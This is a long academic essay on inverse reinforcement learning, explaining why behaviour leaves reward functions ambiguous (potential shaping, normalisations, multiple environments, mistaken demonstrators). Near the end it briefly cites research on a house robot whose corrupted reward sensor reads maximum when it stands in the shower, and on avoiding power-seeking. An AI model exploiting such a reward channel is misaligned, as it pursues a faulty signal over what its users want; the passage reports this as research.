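She gains a state's potential when she enters it and loses the same amount when she leaves. Over a whole history, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the state where she started. Every history that starts at home keeps its old total, and every history that starts at the gym loses 10. Her actions can't change where she started, so her choices stay the same.

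### The general result

The example is an instance of a theorem. In a given environment, two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same Boltzmann policy if and only if there is some potential $\Phi$ for which

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The cancellation just described proves one direction. For the other, suppose that two rewards lead to the same policy. Their action values must have the same gaps in every state, so they can differ only by an amount that depends on the state: $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Lowering every action value in a state by $\Phi(s)$ lowers the value of the state by $\Phi(s)$ too, with or without an entropy bonus. A reward is an action value minus the discounted value of what follows, so

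$$r'=Q'-\gamma\sum_{s'}T\,V'=Q-\Phi-\gamma\sum_{s'}T\,(V-\Phi)=r+\gamma\sum_{s'}T\,\Phi-\Phi.$$

All the reward functions related in this way form an equivalence class, and further observation of the same policy cannot separate them. Cao and colleagues show how large the class is by counting unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any value for each state, and that exactly one reward function then fits those values and the policy. The gym example has four rewards, two independent probabilities and two free numbers.

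Economists and computer scientists each found parts of this result. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They were studying the forward problem, where a designer wants to give a learning system hints without changing the task. Cao and colleagues gave the full two-way characterisation for demonstrators with an entropy bonus.

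Economists have modelled behaviour with unseen influences instead of mistakes since John Rust's work of 1987. Hotz and Miller then related choice probabilities to values, and in 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published the now classical account of what such data identify. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that Rust's type of model and the entropy-bonus model satisfy the same equations if the unseen influences have a suitable distribution, average zero and match the entropy bonus in scale. The same reward then produces the same behaviour in both models, so an identification result for one holds for the other.

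Most of these results assume a finite list of states and actions, whereas a car's speed and position vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In those spaces, the behaviour also leaves the reward completely undetermined on any set of situations that the demonstrator has no chance of meeting, such as a speed of exactly 50 km/h to infinitely many decimal places.

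### How the ambiguity depends on the behavioural model

Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the equivalence class for each standard behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, which introduces a second kind of ambiguity. Suppose the commuter's reward for taking the motorway is 10 if she arrives early, which has probability 0.8, and 0 if she arrives late. Rewards of 9 and 4 would give the same average of 8, so she would choose the same road under either pair. Skalse and Abate call a change that preserves these averages "S′-redistribution", where S′ stands for the next state. They prove that for Boltzmann choice, with or without the entropy bonus, the ambiguity consists only of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

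Still, the two noisy models are not interchangeable. Suppose the woman at the gym behaves as before, but the observer assumes that she has an entropy bonus. If the two actions that end at home have a reward of 0, her behaviour implies a reward of about −0.72 for going to the gym and 1.28 for staying there, compared with −1 and 1 before. Her choices are more evenly balanced at home than at the gym, so an agent who enjoys randomising has an extra reason to be at home. The gym must therefore be more rewarding to explain why she leaves home. Both models leave two numbers free, but here they give different equivalence classes.

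Optimal choices reveal much less about the rewards. If the woman always takes her best action, she always goes to the gym and then never leaves. An observer can explain this by setting the rewards for going and for staying there to 0 and making the other two negative. Values of −0.8 and −2.8 would fit her behaviour, but so would −0.001 and −1,000, so the observer learns which action is best but not by how much.

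A constant reward may fit as well, since it makes every action optimal. To rule it out, the observer must know something about how she breaks ties. Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with some probability. Anything she never does must then be worse than what she does, and her behaviour reveals the full set of optimal policies. They prove that under any other way of breaking ties, the observer can't be sure of even that set. Boltzmann choice also rules out a constant reward, because a Boltzmann demonstrator with a constant reward would go to the gym half the time.

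The difference matters if we want to compare policies that the demonstrator doesn't follow. Under the original rewards, never leaving home is better than travelling back and forth forever. Suppose instead that staying at home has a reward of −5, leaving the gym has a reward of −0.1 and the other two actions have a reward of 0. An optimal demonstrator would behave as before, but travelling back and forth would now be better than never leaving home. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reversal is possible under optimal choice in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. It can't happen under the noisy models, because all rewards in an equivalence class give the same ranking of policies.

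A demonstrator who makes mistakes of a known kind reveals more about the reward function than one who makes none, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. This requires knowing how the mistakes arise, which is much harder when the demonstrator is a person.

### One hidden reward, or a choice of units

Realists and behaviourists can both accept these theorems. For a realist, the woman's true reward is one member of the class, and her behaviour doesn't reveal which. If she stores rewards as the planner with 20 numbers does, her memory might hold 0, −1, 1 and 0 or it might hold 0, 8, 0 and −10, and there is a hidden fact about whether she dislikes the trip.

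But her behaviour in this environment gives little reason to think that she stores rewards at all. On Dietrich and List's argument, anyone who uses a theory that gives the woman a reward function is committed to her having one, though not to any particular one in the class. A more modest theory would attribute only two tendencies to her, one of strength 0.8 to go to the gym when she is at home and one of strength 2.8 to stay when she is at the gym, and it would predict exactly the same behaviour. To prefer the first theory, a realist needs evidence that the four numbers explain something the two tendencies can't. That evidence has to come from outside this environment or from what goes on inside the woman.

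A behaviourist can reply that nothing is hidden, because the members of the class differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, neither of which is the true temperature scale. The scale and zero point of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function are also arbitrary. Potential shaping goes further by giving each state its own zero point.

The comparison with units works well for whole policies, because every reward function in the class gives the same difference in value between any two of them. Starting from home, for example, going to the gym and staying there is always worth exactly 8 more than never leaving. Van der Laan and colleagues rely on this fact. They show that using the log of the policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. An analyst can therefore estimate how much better one policy is than another, by the demonstrator's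 own standards, without deciding what the reward is.

The comparison with temperature scales works less well for single rewards, because potential shaping can reverse which of two rewards is larger, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes the colder of two days the warmer one. Going to the gym has a lower reward than staying at home under the first set of rewards and a higher one under the second. If the only fact is which class the woman's rewards belong to, there is no fact about whether she puts up with the trip for the sake of the gym or makes it for its own sake. Most people would say this difference is real, and a reward function, unlike a list of action values, seems designed to express it.

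A behaviourist about dispositions can reasonably answer that the difference would show up in other choices. Someone who only puts up with the trip, for example, would presumably accept a free lift. This preserves the distinction, but the behaviourist must then give up the claim that the class is the whole fact, because reward functions in the same class can lead to different choices once the environment changes. Only a behaviourist about actual choices can say that the class we get from one environment captures all the facts, and only if the demonstrator never leaves that environment.

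### What normalisations and sparsity add

Researchers often want a single reward, and they get one by adding a rule called a normalisation. Economists usually choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and fix its reward in advance, normally at 0.

Suppose an observer of the woman knows only the gaps of 0.8 and 2.8, and takes the two actions that end at home as anchors. Staying at home pays 0, so it is worth 0.9 times the value of home. Going to the gym is worth 0.8 more than that and is the best action, so the value of home satisfies $V=0.9V+0.8$, which gives 8. Leaving the gym also pays 0, so it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the gym itself is worth 7.2 + 2.8 = 10. The reward for going to the gym must then be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, and the reward for staying there must be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The observer has recovered the original numbers, but other rules applied to the same gaps give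 other numbers:

| Rule | Stay at home | Go to the gym | Stay at the gym | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that end at home pay 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying put pays 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −10 |
| Travelling pays 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Choosing by coin toss pays 0 on average in each state | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Each state has value 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |

The fourth rule belongs to a family that van der Laan and colleagues introduce. Each rule in the family fixes the average reward that a reference policy would earn in each state. An anchor action is the special case where the reference policy always takes that action. The last row is the log-policy reward, adjusted for a demonstrator without an entropy bonus.

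For a realist, each anchor is a factual claim about the demonstrator and might be false. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge, and give the example of an outside option that could reasonably have a reward of zero. A false anchor can make an observer infer another reward with the wrong sign. Suppose the woman's true reward is −3 for leaving the gym, because she hates going home, and 0 for staying at home. Her behaviour then implies a reward of 1.7 for going to the gym and 0.7 for staying there. An observer who wrongly set the reward for leaving to 0 would conclude that she dislikes travelling to the gym, when in fact she enjoys it.

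For a behaviourist who thinks there is no fact about the reward beyond the class, an anchor is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level. It can be inconvenient but not false. This makes the choice of anchor harmless, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the result. A behaviourist who uses the second row of the table can't conclude from the 8 that the woman loves setting off for the gym, because the rule partly determines that number.

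Another way to choose is to prefer sparse rewards, which are mostly zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list sparsity among the structural assumptions that a researcher can build into IRL, and Ng and Russell's preference for small and mostly zero rewards was an early version. In the gym example, six members of the class tie for the most zeros, with two each, and four of them are in the table. If we also ask for the smallest sum of absolute values, three of the six still tie at 2, including the first and third rows.

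Minimising the sum of squares does give a unique answer, as Skalse and Abate prove in general. Here it is about 0.03, −0.48, 0.97 and −0.52, so the woman slightly enjoys staying at home and loses roughly half a unit of reward for travelling in either direction. Skalse and Abate use this kind of rule to measure how far apart two rewards are after removing differences that don't matter. The reward it picks doesn't have to be anyone's true reward for that purpose.

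Sparsity can be more informative in larger environments. A grid of 25 squares with four moves in each has 100 rewards. Potential shaping provides 25 free numbers, enough to turn about 25 of the rewards into zeros for almost any Boltzmann policy, so finding 25 zeros would show nothing about the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator cares about only one square, some reward function in the class has at most four nonzero rewards, which would almost never be true for a policy chosen at random.

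A realist can treat such a coincidence as evidence that something equally simple inside the demonstrator produces the policy. An interpretationist who follows Dennett can say that the sparse reward is a real pattern because it shortens the description so much. The sparse reward is a convenient way of writing the class down for a behaviourist who treats the class as the whole fact. All three can accept that it also shows the policy to be unusually simple, since this is a fact about behaviour.

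## What behaviour in several environments reveals, and what can be predicted without the true reward

The original and shaped rewards for the woman at home and at the gym fit her behaviour equally well, but they lead to different predictions if the road to the gym closes. Suppose she can still set out from home, but a barrier sends her back within the same step. Staying at home for ever is worth 0 under both sets of rewards. Setting out every time is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10 under the original rewards, but under the shaped rewards it gives 8 each time, or 80 in total after discounting. An optimal chooser would therefore stay at home under the original rewards but keep driving up to the barrier under the shaped ones. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with $\lambda=1$, she sets out 27% of the time under the original rewards and 99.97% of the time under the shaped ones.

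Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which are equivalent under one transition law can lead to different behaviour under another. An observer who has picked one reward from the equivalence class may therefore find that it is the wrong one to use under a new transition law. But watching the demonstrator under the new law can help narrow the class down.

### Two environments can be enough

When the road is closed, the woman ends up at home whether she sets out or stays. The two actions therefore have the same future value, so the difference between their action values equals the difference between their immediate rewards. An observer who sees her set out 27% of the time can calculate that the immediate reward for setting out is $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$ lower than for staying.

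This removes nearly all the ambiguity that remained when the road was open. Potential shaping changes the difference between the rewards for setting out and staying by 0.9 times the difference between the potentials of the gym and home. The closed road shows that the difference in rewards is −1, its original value, so the two potentials must be equal. Shaping with equal potentials only adds the same constant to all four rewards. The observer has therefore recovered the rewards 0, −1, 1 and 0, up to a constant that the woman receives whatever she does.

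Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A change to the reward is invisible in one environment if it amounts to potential shaping there, with some potential $\Phi$. It is invisible in another environment if it amounts to potential shaping under that environment's transition law, perhaps with a different potential $\Psi$. A change that is invisible in both must satisfy

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$$

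for every state and action. If only constant potentials solve these equations, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing". For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus, they prove that the policies observed in such a pair either determine the reward up to a constant or are inconsistent with any single reward. The proof depends only on the form of the equivalence class, so it carries over to Boltzmann choice without the bonus.

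The condition isn't very demanding. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations and only $2n$ unknowns. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) test the condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the two transition laws. They generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. A pair of grid worlds that differed only in how often the agent's moves failed to go as intended also passed.

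Changing the demonstrator's patience can also distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. If the woman's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the road is open, she sets out from home half the time under the original rewards and 98% of the time under the shaped ones. But closing a road is usually easier than changing someone's patience, and comparing a patient person with an impatient one helps only if they have the same reward.

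### Which ambiguities experiments can remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) names two sources of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability means that the observations so far don't distinguish two rewards, but observations in some other environment would. Representational unidentifiability means that observations in any environment would fail to distinguish them.

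Amin and Singh study a demonstrator who always chooses optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. In that setting, two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as one reward in different units and count an algorithm as successful if it finds any member of this smaller class.

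An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies, so it might happen to act as if it wanted something, and no number of experiments could rule this out. Amin and Singh therefore allow an algorithm to be wrong about such an agent as long as it is right about all the others.

If the observer can impose any transition law, the number of environments needed to remove experimental unidentifiability grows only logarithmically. The gambles that gave the commuter her utility function show why a few experiments can be enough. Suppose that the best state has reward 1, the worst has reward 0, and the observer wants to find a third state's reward. One environment offers a choice between staying in the third state forever and a coin toss that sends the demonstrator to the best or worst state forever. If the demonstrator prefers the coin toss, the third state's reward is at most 1/2,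 and the next environment can offer a one-in-four chance of the best state. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards, so ten of them locate the reward to within a thousandth.

If a Boltzmann demonstrator's noise level is known, its choice frequencies also determine the scale of the reward, which is why Cao and colleagues' result leaves only a constant undetermined.

In practice, observers can rarely impose whatever transition law they like. They may have only a handful of driving simulators or mazes to choose from, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of observations they need. Suppose the observer sees the woman's behaviour in only two environments: one where the road to the gym is always open, and one where the barrier comes down at random on one trip in a hundred. Mathematically, these two environments still determine her reward up to a constant. But she would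 set out from home 69.0% of the time under the original rewards and 69.2% under the shaped ones, and telling these apart with any confidence would take more than 200,000 observed choices.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how different two environments are using principal angles, which extend the idea of an angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest angle between two transition laws is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. The larger the second-smallest angle, the better a reward inferred from both environments will transfer to a new one. So experimenters can partly address Hadamard's stability condition, which was a problem in a single environment, by choosing two environments for which this angle is large.

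Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate that design. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed.

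### Rewards for trying and rewards for arriving

The two sets of rewards predict different behaviour when the road is closed because the shaped rewards give 8 for setting out, even if the woman never arrives. If the 8 were instead for getting from home to the gym, a failed trip would gain nothing from the difference in potential, because it starts and ends at home. Its reward would be −1, as under the original rewards, and the two sets would predict the same behaviour with the road closed as well.

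Cao and colleagues point out that if a reward can depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under every transition law, which is another consequence of the 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The ambiguity then lies in how the reward is represented, and observing behaviour in more environments cannot resolve it as long as the discount factor stays the same. Changing the discount factor still separates the rewards, because the shaping term is defined for one value of $\gamma$.

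An observer therefore has to decide what rewards can depend on before asking how many environments are enough. That decision affects the claim that other choices would show whether the woman loves the trip or merely puts up with it. If rewards depend on actions, closing the road shows which. But she could love every successful trip and hate every departure from the gym if rewards depend on outcomes, and rearranging the roads would never reveal it. A behaviourist about dispositions has to say either that there is no fact of the matter in that case or that the relevant fact is how she would choose if she were more or less patient.

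### Transfer without full identification

Some features of a reward remain hidden however many environments we observe, though this is often harmless. Suppose the woman's state includes the weather, and she gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day, wherever she is. This doesn't affect her choices, because she can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any variable that depends only on its own past, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. They note that economic models often include such variables, for example customer demand and movements in the stock market.

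An observer who only wants to predict trips to the gym doesn't need to know how much the woman likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when such missing knowledge doesn't affect prediction. Behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if every change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both of the first two also leaves it the same in the third. Watching the demonstrator in the third environment would then teach the observer nothing more about the reward. If the condition fails, some reward fits the first two environments perfectly but gives a suboptimal policy in the third. Rawat and Rust summarise the result as a guarantee of transfer when the transition matrices are linearly independent, but that is not the theorem's condition.

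Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid world with wind that blows the agent off course. Each of the 400 states combines the agent's square with a wind direction. Further demonstrators added no information after the first four, who each faced a different distribution of winds. The recovered reward still differed from the true one by more than a constant, but it produced the right policy under a distribution of winds that no demonstrator had faced.

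Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates. Observing the firm under two levels of volatility did not come close to identifying the reward. Their matrix had rank 552, and identifying the reward up to a constant would need rank 799, so 248 independent changes to the reward would have left the firm's behaviour the same in both environments. The observer could still predict the firm's investment at a much higher volatility. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly, which no number of extra environments would have made possible without that assumption.

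### The premise that one reward governs every choice

A behaviourist about dispositions can accept all these results, because none of the proofs refers to a state inside the demonstrator. They require only that a single reward function would produce the demonstrator's policy in each environment. The look-up agent meets this requirement as well as the planner does, so with enough well-chosen experiments, an observer would attribute the same reward to both agents, up to a choice of units.

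So inferring a reward from a rational demonstrator's behaviour can be a well-posed problem even if nothing in the demonstrator represents a reward. Some reward fits the behaviour, the right environments make it unique apart from its units, and sufficiently different environments make it reasonably stable. This undermines the opening argument, which concluded that if utility reduces to behaviour, recovering a true reward must be an ill-posed aim.

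A realist would still deny that the look-up agent has a true reward. Changing the environment also leaves some questions about mechanism open. Kang proves that an entropy bonus and unseen influences can produce the same behaviour under any transition law, so the observer can't learn from any road closure whether the woman's choices vary because she likes variety or because of circumstances the observer doesn't see. To find out, the observer has to find those circumstances.

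The results also rest on the substantial assumption that one reward governs the demonstrator's choices in every environment. Both Villin et al. and Rolland et al. build it into their definitions of the problem. Without it, an observer couldn't learn anything about the reward in one environment from behaviour in another, since a different log-policy reward could explain the behaviour in each.

An observer can test the premise. The woman's behaviour at home, with the road open and with it closed, determines her reward, and the observer can use that reward to predict what she will do at the gym. When the road was open, she left the gym 6% of the time. If the road from home to the gym is closed, leaving means giving up the gym for good, so the gap in value between staying and leaving rises from 2.8 to 10. She should then leave about once in 22,000 occasions. If she still leaves 6% of the time,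 no single reward fits all her behaviour, which is the other possibility Cao and colleagues allow for.

This failure wouldn't show which assumption was wrong. Her reward might have changed with the road, or she might not plan as far ahead as the observer assumed. But the possibility of such a failure makes the premise an empirical claim. Behaviourists can treat it as the claim that her dispositions have a certain unity, which they could have lacked.

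I think realists have an advantage in environments that nobody has tested. If one stored reward causes the woman's choices on both roads, we have reason to expect it to govern her choices on a third. A behaviourist can only extrapolate from the pattern observed so far. That may be reasonable, but there is evidence that human choices shift with context in ways a fixed reward wouldn't predict, so it matters why the pattern should continue.

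### Predictions that don't depend on which reward is true

An instrumentalist can avoid much of this by asking for predictions instead of a reward. Some predictions are the same for every member of the equivalence class, even when the observer has seen only one environment. Suppose the gym introduces a fee that lowers the woman's reward by 0.5 for every step she stays there. The reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.5 under the original rewards, and from 0 to −0.5 under the shaped rewards. In either case she sets out from home 59% of the time, down from 69%.

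To see why, suppose two rewards differ by potential shaping. Adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still lead to the same behaviour. The argument works for any change that adds a known amount to the reward for an action or removes an option altogether. It fails when an action remains available but leads somewhere else, as happened when the road closed.

It also fails for percentage changes. Suppose a faster road halves the reward, positive or negative, of the trip to the gym. Under the original rewards, the trip becomes less unpleasant and the woman sets out slightly more often, 70% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the trip becomes less enjoyable and she sets out only 60% of the time. An observer who has watched her only on the old road can't predict whether she will go more or less often.

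Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues in 2021 and van der Laan and colleagues in 2026 both found that some predictions about changed circumstances are identified even though the reward isn't. They quote a conclusion that is cautious but leaves "room for optimism", because predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend heavily on the assumptions used to pick a reward, but important classes of predictions don't.

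Economists often need these predictions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little for anyone to learn from past changes what cutting it would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues fitted a model of car ownership to Danish consumers' behaviour and used it to simulate other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. Like the gym's fee, a tax adds a cost to an action, but the analyst also has to know how much people value money compared with everything else, and how car prices would respond.

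We learn little about which reward is true when a robust prediction succeeds. If every reward in the class implies that the woman will set out 59% of the time after the gym introduces its fee, then seeing her do so supports them all equally. It may also support the assumptions they share, such as that she plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. Only predictions on which the rewards disagree could distinguish them, and an observer can't make those predictions without choosing between the rewards.

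### Usefulness and truth in feature matching and route models

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for a learner that matches the expert's feature totals doesn't extend to a new transition law. For example, if the features count how often the woman performs each of her four actions, an observer who has seen her only when the road is open doesn't know what her totals would be when it is closed.

An agent that copied her old policy after the road closed would set out for the gym 69% of the time, whereas she would do so 27% of the time. An agent that adopted the shaped rewards would do worse, driving up to the barrier almost every time. A learner that infers the wrong reward can therefore cope with change less well than one that only imitates.

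A better choice of reward can still make a large difference. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy trained to imitate successful walking failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs. Fu and colleagues' own method learned a reward separately from a shaping potential, and when the damaged ant trained on that reward, it developed a new crawling gait. The method's guarantee covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone. Within those limits, separating the reward from the potential made the learned reward more useful to the engineers, and an instrumentalist can explain that usefulness without any claim about what the original walker wanted.

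The Google Maps route model by Barnes and colleagues recommends better routes, which shows that its fitted reward contains a lot of useful information about how drivers choose among existing roads. But with 360 million parameters, many different rewards could fit equally well, and better recommendations on the same road network don't necessarily distinguish between them.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in transport models. A flexible reward can absorb errors in the data, routes that were never available and the effects of congestion. Suppose a locked gate keeps drivers off a short cut, but the map shows the road as open. A model could fit this behaviour by giving the short cut a large negative reward. Its recommendations would be good while the gate stayed locked, but if the owner opened it, the model would still predict that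 drivers avoid the short cut.

Tran and colleagues conclude that a reward which reproduces current behaviour may not credibly predict the effects of a toll or a road closure. They find that the evidence for learned models of travel is strongest for tasks such as planning on a large network, and limited for actual interventions and for transfer between networks. They add that testing whether a model has recovered preferences requires an intervention or data whose true parameters are known. This seems right to me, and instrumentalists have reason to care too, since a planner considering a bridge closure needs a model that works for closures.

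### Habits and false beliefs

All the predictions so far assume the demonstrator knows how the environment has changed. Suppose someone closes the road to the gym but the woman doesn't find out, perhaps because she blames each failed trip on bad luck. She still sets out from home 69% of the time and leaves the gym 6% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows the road is closed can explain both figures with a single reward function that assigns 0 to staying at home, 0.8 to setting out, 0.8 to staying at the gym and −2 to leaving it.

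This reward fits her behaviour perfectly on both roads, and by Cao and colleagues' theorem it is the only one that does, up to a constant. But it describes someone who enjoys setting off and doesn't care whether she arrives, while the real woman dislikes the trip and makes it to get to the gym.

These numbers are the log-policy reward with 0.8 added to each. That reward gives every state the same value, so where an action leads makes no difference. It fits any demonstrator whose policy stays the same when the environment changes, including one who acts from habit and one who hasn't noticed the change. If the environments are value-distinguishing, an observer who assumes that such demonstrators have full knowledge and plan ahead will conclude that all of them care only about the next step.

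The mistake would show if someone told her about the barrier. The observer would predict no change, but she would then set out only 27% of the time. A behaviourist about dispositions can therefore count what she would do with better information among the facts that make up her reward. But the observer then has to vary what she believes as well as where the roads go, and has to know when a belief has changed.

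Economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players that instead treats the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infers what servers believe about their chances when they aim in different directions. The rules of tennis make that reward plausible, but the study still needs further restrictions on the form of those beliefs. For most of what people do, an observer knows neither the reward nor the beliefs, so someone with a sensible goal and a false belief could make the same choices as someone with a strange goal and accurate beliefs.

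## Demonstrators who make mistakes: many pairs of goals and biases fit the same behaviour

A false belief about a road can stop a person from acting in line with her goals, and so can forgetting, procrastinating, planning badly or giving in to cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes a person makes can learn nothing about her goals from her behaviour alone. They also argue, less conclusively, that a preference for simple explanations wouldn't help.

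A woman drinks four cups of coffee every working day. She may like coffee and be getting what she wants, or she may want to stop but fail every morning because she can't wake up without it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helper should make her coffee if the first is true and help her cut down if the second is.

The example comes from a reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong. The comment also gives a more alarming example, in which a machine might infer that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, because anyone who tried it would be happy and would act as if they wanted more.

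### Planners and rewards

To separate goals from mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1. $p$ is her planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy:

$$p:\mathcal{R}\to\Pi.$$

The planner contains all of the demonstrator's rationality and biases. Here "planner" means a rule, whereas in the earlier comparison with a look-up table it meant an agent with 20 stored rewards. Optimal choice and Boltzmann choice are both planners in the new sense, and so is a rule that always takes the best action except when there is coffee in the room.

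A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For the coffee drinker, one compatible pair has a reward of 1 for drinking and 0 for abstaining, with a planner that picks the action with the higher reward. Another has a reward of 0 for drinking and 1 for abstaining, with a planner in which cravings override the reward.

The earlier identifiability results show which rewards would produce the observed policy when the planner is known. Here the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann make the rest of the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the policy and the environment exactly. They use deterministic policies for simplicity, but a state can include the whole history, so a policy can be as complicated as a person's habits.

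### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p_\pi$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p_\pi(R)=\pi$ for every $R$.

Planners less extreme than one that ignores its input can also fit the behaviour. For any reward function, we can define a planner that pursues every other reward perfectly but, when given this one, makes whatever mistakes produce the observed policy. The woman who goes to the gym might want above all to stay at home, and go each time through a lapse of will. Nothing she does contradicts this explanation, though it is hard to believe.

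The theorem also shows that any planner able to produce the policy from at least one reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could not produce it from any reward function.

An observer who knew the planner was missing only one number for each state, and a second environment could supply nearly all of them. If the planner is unknown, the observer is missing every number in the reward function, and more environments may not help, because the planner can make different mistakes in each. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to the experimental and representational kinds that Amin and Singh described. Not knowing the planner also weakens the earlier test of whether one reward governs all the gym-goer's choices, because she might have one reward but make more mistakes on one road than on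 the other.

We can put the same point in terms of probability. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each pair before seeing any behaviour. Every compatible pair predicts the policy with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{P(p_1,R_1\mid \pi)}{P(p_2,R_2\mid \pi)}=\frac{P(p_1,R_1)}{P(p_2,R_2)}.$$

An observer who starts out thinking the woman is three times as likely to enjoy her coffee as to be failing to stop drinking it will still think so after watching her drink ten thousand cups. The observer's conclusion about her goal depends on assumptions about how she chooses, which the observer can't learn by watching her.

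### What it costs to act in ignorance

Suppose a household robot has to help the coffee drinker without knowing which explanation is right. Each morning for ten mornings, it can either brew coffee or lock the machine away. If she wants coffee, brewing is worth 1 and locking is worth −1. If she wants to stop, the values are reversed. The best possible score is therefore 10 in either case. A robot that always brews scores 10 if she wants coffee and −10 if she wants to stop. A robot that alternates scores 0 in both cases, which is 10 short of the best possible score, and no plan guarantees a smaller shortfall.

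The general result concerns regret, which is the difference between the best achievable value and the value a policy actually achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^\pi_R.$$

If the helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy $\pi$ it follows,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \frac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

So its worst possible regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. To prove this, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest values that a policy can achieve under a given reward function $R$. A policy with value $V$ has regret $M-V$. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the policy's value becomes $-V$ and the best achievable value becomes $-m$, so its regret is $V-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever $V$ is, so at least one of them is half of $M-m$ or more. If we choose the $R$ for which $M-m$ is largest,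 then $M-m$ is the largest regret that any policy can have, which gives the bound.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive faulty reward signals. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Without further assumptions, the robot has no basis for treating the shower reading as less reliable than the reading it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty sensor with a faulty planner, which distorts how the reward is turned into behaviour.

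*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem about the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses. In its example, only one of two states gives reward, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever state gives the reward.

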